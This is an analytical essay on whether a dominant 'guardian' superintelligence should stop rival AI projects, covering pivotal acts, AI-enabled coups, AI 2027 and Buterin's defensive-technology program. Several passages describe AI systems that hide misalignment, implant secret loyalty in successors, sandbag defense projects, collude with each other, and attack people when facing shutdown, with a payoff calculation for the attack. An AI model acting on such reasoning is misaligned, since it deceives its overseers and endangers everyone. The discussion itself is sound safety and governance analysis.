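Filters, vaccines and DNA screening protect against dangers people have anticipated. A superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody has thought of, so some writers want the first aligned superintelligence to become humanity's guardian and stop anyone from building a rival.

The strongest case for a dominant AI comes from unknown weapons. Each defense covers one kind of attack, so an attacker needs only one kind that no defense covers. Suppose a superintelligence can find 20 new weapons, and defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of being ready for each. The chance that they are ready for all 20 is about 36 percent. Preventing the search for weapons would protect against all 20 at once, but that would mean finding and stopping everyone who might search for them, and perhaps only another superintelligence could do that.

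### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls a decisive step of this kind a pivotal act. The term caught on in 2020 and 2021, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, an article on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky's original definition covers actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Many people use the term more narrowly. According to a comment under *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, it usually means ending the period in which random people could suddenly kill everyone with AI or a bioweapon.

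Yudkowsky sets out the argument for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. His argument has five steps:

1. Within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world with AI, about five others will be able to do it too.
2. A misaligned AI that powerful would kill everyone, so nobody would get a second try.
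3. If the leading developers hold back, they only delay the disaster, because weaker groups will catch up as chips and algorithms improve.
4. Whoever first has a powerful aligned AI must therefore use it to stop everyone else.
5. No AI able to do that is safe merely because it is weak.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs," which means destroying the chips that developers use to train AI, perhaps with tiny machines that find them. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks a pivotal act would take only slightly less power than that. He says an AI that posted well-informed arguments on Twitter would be much safer, but it wouldn't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. He would accept an AI that performed a pivotal act with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people, because he thinks humanity will otherwise almost certainly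 go extinct.

Competitors do catch up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's first result on a simulated company network about a month later, although taking over a test network is very different from destroying the world. The fourth step is weaker because it assumes that whoever builds the AI must also be the one to stop everyone else.

Andrew Critch disputes this assumption in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that some project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. Critch also thinks humanity should develop ways to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies planning to do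 it themselves.

One skeptic reasonably challenged Critch to start with something much easier, such as getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The United States made DNA screening compulsory in November 2026, but only for purchases made with federal money. Critch shows that the guardian need not be an AI company, but does not show that governments will act in time.

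A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that the concept encourages people to look for heroic actions, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. Ten modest measures that each cut a risk by 20 percent would together cut it by 89 percent, though none would count as a pivotal act. However, a determined AI project might evade all ten in the same way.

MIRI now emphasizes government action. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2025) calls for an aggressive policy response, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI's governance team, favors an internationally agreed halt to advanced AI development.

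### Many owners of obedient AI

Solving alignment would not make people safe from one another. The alignment researcher Seth Herd makes this case in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), which has five premises:

1. Developers will align the first AGI to follow orders, because the people in charge like power and because obedience is probably easier to build than good values.
2. AI will improve gradually enough that stopping every other project would be difficult. An attempt would rely on hacking and elaborate monitoring, and it might fail or start a nuclear war, so the people in charge may not dare to try.
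3. More and more people will therefore own AGI that can improve itself.
4. Whoever attacks first will probably win. An AI could hide, build factories that copy themselves, and make itself smarter until it had a weapon that worked.
5. Cruel owners will be quicker than decent ones to order such an attack.

Herd concludes that extinction or a permanent dystopia would follow. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others even though all would do better if everyone cooperated. The players face it only once, and their number keeps growing.

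A commenter pointed out a conflict between the second and fourth premises. If the first attack wins, it must also prevent anyone from building another AI, so it is a successful pivotal act. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, which may make decent people put it off until someone worse does it. He later decided that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act despite the risk. In that case, the main danger is whoever gets AGI first, rather than a large number of owners.

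The fourth premise depends on how the other owners behave. Suppose an owner secretly controls one percent of the world's robots and computers and doubles them every month, while everyone else's double once a year. The secret owner overtakes everyone else combined in about seven months, but would never do so if theirs also doubled every month. Herd's attacker therefore needs the others to hold back and fail to notice its growth.

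The danger also grows with the number of owners. If each owner has a 0.1 percent chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.9 percent with nine owners and 63 percent with a thousand. Herd notes that nuclear deterrence has survived so far with only nine countries involved. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could also survive for a while, though not indefinitely. At 0.9 percent a year, the chance of an attack over a century is about 59 percent. Reducing a thousand owners to nine would remove most of the yearly danger without creating a single dominant owner, but it might only delay an attack.

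Herd hopes that the first people with superhuman AI will declare a global moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the AI's benefits. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to give an AI good values, and hand control to a "sovereign" superintelligence with those values.

### Is concentrated power necessary?

A LessWrong post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, reaches a similar conclusion by way of cheap weapons. Its argument for concentrated power has four premises:

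1. Advanced AI will make it possible to design at least one cheap weapon that could kill nearly everyone and that nobody can defend against.
2. Training such an AI will keep getting cheaper, so more people will be able to do it.
3. Deterrence breaks down as the number of people with the weapon grows.
4. Only a central authority that is stronger than everyone else can keep the AI from spreading.

On this view, the authority should get superintelligence first and remove the dangerous capabilities before other people use it. The public could still have an AI that discovers medicines, for example, but it would refuse to design a bioweapon. The authority should act early, because enforcement becomes more intrusive as training gets cheaper.

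The first premise requires only one unstoppable weapon, so good defenses against software attacks and ordinary viruses do not refute it. But the weapon must also be within reach of many groups. Mirror life might be very hard to defend against, yet governments can enforce a moratorium on it as long as only a few dozen laboratories could attempt it. The fourth premise doesn't require a single ruler. The post predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take over the AI supply chain together, and that neither will have a decisive advantage over the other.

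The post also argues that such a world might be tolerable. If AI makes goods and labor extremely plentiful, a few generous rulers could give everyone a very good life while giving up little themselves. Less generous rulers could not easily stop them, because each ruler would have weapons terrible enough to deter an attack, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the United States. This safeguard depends on several rulers having independent weapons, so a single guardian would remove it.

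A critic replied that people also have an urge to dominate others, which is often stronger than their generosity. In his view, ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant shoot a knight, so they should keep some ability to threaten the powerful. The post's author conceded that he had given too little weight to rulers who want bad outcomes.

The critic's remedy works better with rifles than with pandemics. A government might treat a million citizens more carefully if each of them could shoot an official. But if each could start a pandemic that killed billions, at least one probably would, given Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million would willingly destroy civilization.

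### Stopping rivals and ruling the world

The two definitions of a pivotal act describe different roles for a guardian. It might prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence for 20 years while people improve their defenses and learn to align AI, or it might control the world permanently. Herd's plan includes both a temporary moratorium and a permanent sovereign AI.

Temporary prevention sounds far more modest, but a guardian that has to impose it by force probably needs enough power to rule. Destroying the world's AI chips would set rivals back only until they made more. The guardian would have to watch the factories and overpower any government that protected one. If it could do that to every government, it could also make them obey on other matters. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Herd writes that whoever has the strongest AI could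 probably use its defensive power for attack at will. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

A temporary ban could also make the guardian's lead permanent. Suppose the guardian starts out twice as capable as its nearest rival and doubles its capability every year while the ban keeps everyone else from improving. After ten years it is about 2,000 times as capable as that rival. If the ban applied to the guardian too, it would still be only twice as capable, and its rivals would have some chance of catching up when the ban ended.

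The power to prevent rival AIs need not be enough to rule if the strongest countries agree to the ban. They could jointly control the supply of chips while keeping their own armies and the right to withdraw. An inspector they let into every chip factory could enforce the ban without being able to collect taxes or silence critics. But the power to prevent rival AIs is enough to rule when one party must impose the ban on everyone else, as Yudkowsky's version requires.

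### Mistakes nobody can correct

People usually make technology safe by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. MIRI argues that this would fail with a superintelligence that had the wrong goal. The AI would be less likely to achieve that goal if people changed the goal or shut the AI down, so it would try to prevent both. It might also appear aligned until it was too strong to stop.

A guardian with good intentions could still do harm. A commenter on Herd's 2024 article says that nobody foresaw the industrial revolution changing the climate, and that a superintelligence would probably cause similar surprises. People also disagree about which values are right. A guardian with the values of 1800 might have protected slavery, and nobody could have overruled it later.

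Defenders of a guardian can reply that it should follow instructions rather than fixed values. Herd thinks an obedient AI would let people notice and correct mistakes as it became more capable. This would help with honest mistakes if the AI really was obedient and its owners wanted to correct them. But obedience also gives the guardian's power to whoever issues the instructions.

### When the owners seize power

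Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what those people could do. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all. For example, a head of state might demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers might never decide what the robots should do if an order is illegal.

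The head of an AI company could also order its AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and those successors could do the same to the next generation. An army might eventually buy robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. The plotters might not need the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene.

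Forethought considers the danger of an AI-enabled coup significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI. A coup in the leading country could let its leaders dominate the rest of the world, and AI could keep them in power indefinitely. A comment on the LessWrong version, *AI-enabled coups*, adds that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily have people monitor it while it did so. A human coup might therefore give a misaligned AI its best opportunity to take power itself.

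Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties. It advises governments to avoid a centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. These measures divide power, whereas a dominant guardian has to concentrate it. Several people could each hold a veto over the guardian's actions, but this would protect the public only if at least one of them could not be bribed, threatened or replaced.

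Herd answers in his 2026 article that secure power might make people better. He argues that past rulers did most of their harm out of greed, fear or ignorance. Leopold II of Belgium brutalized people in the Congo for rubber, and Russian nobles exploited serfs because freeing them would have ruined the nobles. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need nobody's labor, fear no rival and have an honest adviser. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent and the chance of a terrible one at 1 to 10 percent. He would still prefer to slow AI development, and he favors a small cooperative group over one person.

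There is little direct evidence for this, since nobody has ever held such power. Herd says everything he knows about the serfs comes from asking AI models. His argument also doesn't fit well with his earlier one, that the most ruthless owner was likely to win. Both could be true if a fairly ordinary leader took control before AI spread widely, but then it would matter enormously who took control first.

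A critic in the discussion of *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate between Herd and the blogger cousin_it, objects that Herd seems to assume the ruler has the same small chance each day of asking the AI to help him become a better person. If that chance is 0.01 percent a day, the ruler has a 97 percent chance of asking within a century. But if the daily chance halves every year as he gets used to flattery and luxury, he has only about a 7 percent chance of ever asking. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

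### Provoking rivals

An attempt to gain dominance could cause a disaster before any guardian existed. Critch argues that a company planning to shut down its competitors by force would frighten them and make them race harder. It would also have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and these employees might distrust one another. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

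Governments would react similarly, and they have much larger weapons. Barnett and Scher consider an American national project that seeks control over global AI development. They think it would be good at keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but would carry high risks of war, loss of control over the AI, and lock-in. For example, Russia might threaten nuclear war if the United States tried to build a superintelligence, or rival states might sabotage each other's projects. Even if the project produced a superintelligence, it could fail to achieve dominance because it might be unable to prevent nuclear retaliation.

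Supporters could try to reassure other countries by offering them a share of the benefits and a say in how the guardian behaves. Herd's plan includes shared benefits. The offer would be more convincing before the guardian had a decisive advantage, since afterward nobody could make its owners keep their promises. Keeping the project secret would avoid an early confrontation, but a rival that discovered it would have good reason to expect the worst.

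### Comparing the risks

A simple calculation with invented numbers can compare the risk of living without a guardian to the risk of creating one. Suppose that without a guardian the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year, which comes to 9.5 percent over 20 years and 39 percent over a century. Suppose also that creating a guardian carries a one-off 20 percent chance of an equally bad outcome, with no further risk if it goes well. The 20 percent might consist of a 10 percent chance that the guardian is misaligned, 6 percent that its owners abuse it, and 4 percent that the attempt causes a catastrophic war.

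| Yearly risk without a guardian | Total over 20 years | Total over 100 years | Years until the total reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 223 |
| 0.22% | 4% | 20% | 101 |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% | 45 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 22 |
| 2% | 33% | 87% | 11 |

Over a century, the guardian is the safer choice if the yearly risk without one is more than about 0.22 percent. Over 20 years, the threshold is about 1.1 percent.

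Whether a guardian is worth the risk can depend on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the yearly risk without one stays at 0.5 percent, the guardian is the better choice only if the danger lasts more than about 45 years. If better defenses halve that yearly risk every 20 years, the total risk without a guardian never reaches 15 percent, so the guardian is the worse choice.

Other assumptions matter too:

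- If only a quarter of the catastrophes without a guardian are permanent and people recover from the rest, the chance of a permanent loss over a century is about 12 percent, so the guardian is worse.
- If the guardian also has a yearly chance of going wrong after a successful start, it loses its advantage over a century once that chance exceeds about 0.28 percent.
- If the chance that the guardian goes wrong at the start is 5 percent, it is worth creating over a century when the yearly risk without it is more than about 0.05 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, the yearly risk has to be more than about 2.3 percent.

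Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the AI would be aligned. Herd's estimate of a 1 to 10 percent chance of a terrible outcome assumes that the AI is loyal to its owner. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively, largely because they expect a superintelligence built with current methods to be misaligned. Someone who accepts MIRI's view could agree that rival superintelligences are very dangerous and still oppose building one as a guardian.

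### Would settling space make the need permanent?

A guardian that is needed only until people have good defenses can eventually be retired. But Herd suspects that the danger would never end if people settled space, because colonies could develop new weapons far from anyone who might stop them. Other colonies could threaten to destroy any colony that attacked, but he expects an accident or a betrayal would happen sooner or later anyway.

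Distance would also make a guardian's job harder. If a colony ten light-years away began a secret weapons program, the news would take at least ten years to reach Earth, and any response would take at least ten more. The guardian would need a copy of itself in every colony, probably sent with the first settlers. Each copy would have to remain aligned and keep cooperating with the others for as long as the colony lasted. If their goals diverged, the copies would become the rival superintelligences the guardian was supposed to prevent.

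But distance also protects people. Suppose there are 1,000 colonies, and each has a 0.01 percent chance each year of producing an attacker. If an attacker can destroy every colony, the chance of losing them all is about 9.5 percent a year. If distance limits it to destroying its own, humanity loses one colony every ten years on average, and settlers from elsewhere can replace it.

Settling space would therefore make the need for a guardian permanent only if attackers could reach distant colonies and overcome their defenses. Nobody knows whether they could. If they could, a guardian would need an extremely low yearly chance of failure, because even a 0.01 percent chance each year compounds to about 63 percent over 10,000 years. It would also be wise to answer this question before the first colonists leave, because calling them back would be hard.

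### How much power the guardian needs

Yudkowsky's argument requires a decisive advantage, at least while the guardian stops existing projects against their owners' will. The moratorium Herd hopes for would require less than that if every government able to build a superintelligence joined. Joint control of a chokepoint such as advanced chips might then be enough, for as long as those chips were needed to build a superintelligence. The LessWrong case for concentrated power also requires two governments that together dominate everyone else but can each resist the other.

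A shared chokepoint would fail if a major power refused to join, or if small groups could build a superintelligence on ordinary computers. The case for a decisive advantage would then be much stronger.

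## Buterin's case for defensive technology against AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin thinks ordinary defenses could hold out against a hostile superintelligence, as long as no AI gets too far ahead of the rest. If he is right, humanity would not need a guardian with a decisive advantage. His proposals for clean air and secure software are part of a larger program to make the world harder to attack without putting anyone in charge of it.

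### Speeding up defense

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) named this program d/acc. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential development, and "acc" stands for acceleration. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology in general to advance faster. Buterin agrees that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. He favors those that make defense easier, especially if people can use them without depending on a large central authority.

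He divides defensive technology into four kinds:

- Large-scale physical defense includes missile interceptors, but Buterin thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure. He expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, so a town that could feed and power itself would be much safer.
- Biological defense includes cleaner air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people can make locally.
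- Cyber defense deals with attacks in which everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as the theft of money from an online wallet.
- Information defense deals with cases in which people disagree about that, such as disputed news. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, a system on Twitter that displays corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

Buterin also thinks that easy defense helps free societies survive. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he partly credits its mountains, which make the country hard to invade. He sees the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe, where armies could move easily. But a few chosen examples prove little. Easy defense can also protect a dictatorship, and North Korea is mountainous too.

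In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes the risks of leaving out part of the program. If technology spreads widely but favors attackers, the world faces either catastrophe or a protector who takes permanent control. If a central authority directs the defense, it may itself be the danger. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. If everyone agrees to slow down, anyone who breaks the agreement gains an advantage.

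Buterin doubts that the public would accept a single guardian in any case. In 2023 he ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather let one group monopolize advanced AI for a decade or delay it by a decade for everyone. In each poll, the group was a company, a government or an international body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin's followers don't represent the general public, but many of them like technology, so one might have expected them to dislike delay.

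### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. By March 2027 its AI is better at programming than any human, and the company improves its methods four times as fast as it could with people alone, rising to fifty times as fast by September. Its newest AI is misaligned, hides this, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In August the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, so OpenBrain feels pressure to keep going.

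AI 2027 has two endings. In the hopeful one, OpenBrain slows down to make sure people can understand how its AI reasons. In the other, it races on, and company and government leaders trust an AI that is deceiving them. An AI called Consensus-1 eventually controls the world, spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons and drones.

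Kokotajlo and colleagues treated the dates as uncertain. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Buterin also expects slower progress, but he questions whether Consensus-1 could win so easily even if everything before the attack happened on schedule.

### The second-strongest AI

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's defenses barely change. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and a world with such medicine would presumably be much better at stopping infections. Buterin imagines people wearing a device that could make and inject a treatment for a new disease as soon as they caught it.

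He also argues that if the strongest AI can rebuild much of the planet by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to protect people's buildings against germs by then, and it could help secure their software. It would only have to do this well enough and early enough to prevent the strongest AI from winning easily. It wouldn't have to be able to beat that AI in a war.

A superintelligent AI might instead persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Each person would then have help from an AI almost as brilliant as the one trying to persuade them. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that runs on the user's phone and checks for scams and rumors. Equipping everyone might take too long, but Buterin thinks it could be enough at first to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the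 most important decisions.

The more such an AI has to lose, the more the risk of partial failure would deter it. Suppose it values complete victory at 100, a failed attack at 0 and its present position at 90. It should attack only if its chance of victory is above 90 percent. If people are about to shut it down, and it values its present position at only 20, a chance above 20 percent is enough.

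Deterrence of this kind would therefore be weakest in an emergency, when people had discovered that the AI was misaligned and were trying to stop it. An AI that expected its chances to improve could also wait. People could use that time to strengthen their defenses, but only if they realized they needed to.

### Three conditions

Buterin lists three conditions for defending whole societies rather than a few enthusiasts:

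1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold. Some countries have a single national police command and others have many local forces, and AI will probably force all of them to reorganize. Governments might all buy their systems from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, or they might choose open-source systems and develop some of their own. He is more hopeful about the second condition than most security professionals are, and he thinks the internet's gradual division into smaller communities helps with the third.

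The conditions are not independent, however. If they were, and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all three would hold about half the time. But if a country bought its police robots, security software and personal assistants from the same company, one misaligned AI could make all three conditions fail at once. Using separate suppliers would reduce this danger but not remove it. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) noted that even hundreds of companies would train their AI with similar methods and data, so their products might share the same faults.

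### Protecting sheep or hunting wolves

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves." Clean air protects people even from a terrorist nobody has identified, while surveillance works only if someone finds the terrorist in time. He also thinks universal surveillance is unworkable unless one power dominates the world, because rivals would see it as a threat. A powerful AI might also take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

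Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better when it is available, but says it sometimes isn't. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because having everyone wear body armor would be impractical. Buterin made much the same concession about body armor in 2023. The two methods also help each other. If armor limits how many people one attacker can kill, the police can miss a few attackers without losing civilization.

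Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree mainly about superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks the world might tolerate some weaker misaligned AI systems, but the strongest ones must be aligned because no defense will stop them. Buterin worries more about relying on the strongest AI to be aligned, since people would have no other protection if it wasn't.

In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build the defenses in time. If defensive AI tends to stay ahead, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of the delusions some develop with chatbots? He added that even COVID-19 had not led governments to end research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses. These examples do not refute Buterin's claim that good defenses are possible, but they are a good reason to doubt that anyone will build them in time.

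### Who would own the rival AI?

Buterin's argument depends on a second-strongest AI that is independent of the strongest. Kokotajlo replies that such an AI might not exist by 2029. He imagines the leading companies using 2028 to buy, join or crush their competitors, so that nearly all new technology comes from OpenBrain or DeepCent. If those two companies' AI systems made a deal with each other, the rest of the world would be powerless.

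He admits that the published scenario did not spell this out for the ending in which everyone dies, so Buterin found a real gap. But the rest of the story makes a merger plausible. AI 2027 describes an American plan to seize the data centers of OpenBrain's domestic rivals in an emergency. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 percent to 50 percent, while DeepCent had 10 percent. The plan is meant to preserve America's lead over China, but it would eliminate the companies that could have protected Americans from OpenBrain.

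The rival AI also has to be on people's side. Kokotajlo thinks making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months, so the companies closest to the lead would probably have cut the same corners as the leader. Several misaligned AI systems might conspire against humanity. He adds that American officials would be foolish to rely on an adviser made by DeepCent, and that in his story nobody else could make one good enough.

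Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning the war. If France made its power grid and networks impossible to hack, it would still face an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Buterin could reply that a single AI need not control an army of that size. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, suggested using different companies' AIs in different military units, though he feared that all of these AIs might be misaligned.

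The leading AI might also pretend to help with defense. Kokotajlo imagines it running dozens of impressive projects but neglecting the few that could stop it from taking over. Davidson proposed that OpenBrain test for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts had found, OpenBrain would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to.

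Kokotajlo doubted that Davidson's test would settle anything, because people would disagree about whether a missing project was sinister or merely reflected different priorities. He compared the situation to that of OpenAI, which does not spend heavily on reforms to limit its own power and whose critics cannot agree on what that proves. Finnveden replied that if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defenses built, their pressure would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed, provided they also distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees. The test therefore works best in a company that is already suspicious of its AI, and such a company might never have let the AI become so powerful.

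Buterin had doubts about keeping several AI systems in balance. In *My techno-optimism* he recalled efforts to keep any one program from running too much of the Ethereum network. The share run by Prysm, the most popular program, fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people worked to reduce it. He feared that an AI able to improve itself might pull ahead very quickly, and that nothing could restore the balance once AI was more powerful than people. In his 2025 reply, he treats the size of the lead as something people can still influence. The two views are compatible if people act before the lead becomes large.

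### Is six months a long time?

Kokotajlo thinks an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose. The stronger AI might find a plan the defender had missed, or sabotage the defender's preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead and at least one had an aligned AI.

Davidson answered that six months seems fine, because both a takeover and a broad defense would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. His argument amounts to a simple condition. The defenders are ready in time if

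defenders' delay + time to build defenses < time the attacker needs

If an attacker needs three years to build a robot army, defenders who start six months later and need two years to prepare will finish six months before the attacker. If the attacker needs only one year, the same defenders will finish eighteen months too late, and they would still be a year too late if they had started on the same day.

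Davidson's answer is therefore much stronger for robot armies than for germs. An attacker might make a virus in a small laboratory, while defenders would have to refit millions of buildings to clean their air. The size of the AI lead would then matter less than how many buildings had clean air before the race began, which is an argument for starting Buterin's program now.

His answer is also weaker if factories can quickly build more factories. The table shows how many times as much equipment the leader would have if both sides grew at the same rate but the rival started later.

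| Leader's head start | Equipment doubles every year | Every six months | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

When equipment doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70 percent as much as the leader and could defend itself if defense had even a modest advantage. When it doubles every month, the rival has less than 2 percent as much. Kokotajlo and Davidson could agree on how many months the leader is ahead and still disagree about the outcome because they expect different rates of growth.

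### How far ahead the leaders are

Leads in 2026 were fairly short. In May, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The gap between leading companies could be even smaller. For example, GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's first result within about a month. Different companies have also held the top position on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so holding it has not let a company shut out its competitors.

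This supports Buterin's assumption that a strong rival would exist, at least for now. But it doesn't contradict the scenario, because Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined OpenBrain's competitors as three to nine months behind and thought that such a short lead would be enough.

We also cannot tell from today's gaps what would happen if AI sped up its own development. In the scenario's August 2027, American AI research moves 25 times as fast as it would without AI, and Chinese research 10 times as fast. If those rates lasted six months, the American side would make 150 months of progress at the pace without AI and the Chinese side 60, widening the gap by seven and a half years. Tests of current models cannot show whether this will happen, because it depends on AI that does most of the research itself. They may also miss models that companies use internally and have not released.

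Rapid progress might help the followers if it soon ran into limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of reducing the cost of training a model to a given ability. If human researchers would exhaust the possible improvements in five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would exhaust them in about 18 to 37 days. The followers could then catch up unless the leader found a new kind of improvement. A six-month lead could therefore lose nearly all its value once the leader reached such a limit, even if it could have been decisive earlier.

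### When a shield helps the attacker

Political scientists also object to programs like d/acc because a technology's effect on the offense-defense balance depends on who has it and what other weapons they own. Buterin grants that some technologies are hard to classify and that their roles can change, but he regards these as edge cases. Jervis's example of a navy, which can guard merchant ships or blockade a port, suggests that some of the most important technologies are hard to classify.

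A missile shield is the standard example of a defense that can help an attacker. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles, and its rival builds a shield that stops 90 percent of those fired at it. If the country fires all 100, ten get through. If the rival attacks first and destroys 90 of them on the ground, only one of the remaining ten gets through. The shield protects the rival far better if it strikes first, so the country has reason to fear the shield and build more missiles. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit such shields.

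Even clean air could make attacking others safer. A country that reduced R below 1 before its neighbors did could release a disease abroad and expect only a small outbreak at home. Likewise, a government that secured its computers years before its rivals could attack theirs with less fear of retaliation. The danger is greatest while only some countries are protected, and it mostly disappears once all of them are.

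Buterin's insistence on sharing technology is therefore important to his case. He reports that Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall, requires the biological projects it supports to be open source. Sharing a design makes the defense available to rivals, but a rich government that wanted to reassure poorer neighbors would also have to help pay for their filters.

### Keeping rivals close

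People need only parity to use most of these defenses. Buterin's case can also hold if one AI leads the others, as long as the others could jointly resist it. It fails once an attacker has a decisive advantage, and air filters and secure software do little to prevent one developer from buying or seizing the others.

Buterin's main answer is to spread AI widely. He thinks hostility to open models and calls to beat China have become more dangerous, because both could leave the world with one dominant AI. Kokotajlo agrees about open models and agrees that there are alternatives to building one dominant AI. But open models can also help terrorists. Spreading AI makes a takeover by the leader less likely but an attack by a small group more likely, so it is worth doing only if defenses against small groups arrive in time.

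The critics Buterin took most seriously said that defensive technology would not be ready in time. They argued that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, whereas his program could take decades. In his 2025 restatement of d/acc, he proposed liability rules in response. Users, suppliers and developers of AI could be liable for the damage it does. So could the owners of any equipment it hijacks, which would give them a strong reason to secure that equipment.

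If liability were not enough, Buterin would support an international ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This would mean controlling a chokepoint, but he wants several international bodies to share that control and the same restrictions to apply to everyone, including armed forces. Kokotajlo also favors international control of AGI development, and thinks it could work even if offense generally beats defense. He compares it to the UN Security Council, a single authority without a single ruler. Another commenter objected that the council's five permanent members can veto anything they dislike.

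Buterin thinks such a pause would be temporary. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do about five years later. Controlling large data centers would then no longer be enough, so the defenses would have to be in place by that time.

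## AI systems that check one another

Buterin hopes that a strong second AI would help people defend themselves against the strongest one. A more ambitious proposal is to have many AI systems, built and owned by different parties, watch and restrain one another so that none could seize control. One company's AI might run a port, a rival's might audit the port's computers, and a government's might look for data centers that use more electricity than they report. If any of these systems secretly began gathering power, the others would warn people and help cut it off.

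*The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, suggests that several would probably be safer, because people would be less likely to lose all their power. But having several systems does not guarantee that they will restrain one another. Mutual checking has four requirements:

- Detection: the other systems must notice an attempt to seize control.
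- Independence: they must not all have the same faults and blind spots.
- Means to respond: they must be able to stop the attempt before it succeeds.
- No profitable collusion: a system must expect to gain less from joining a plot than from exposing it.

### When cheating pays

Security experts often speak of a defender's dilemma, in which the defender must stop every attack but the attacker needs to succeed only once. After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, it told her that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always.

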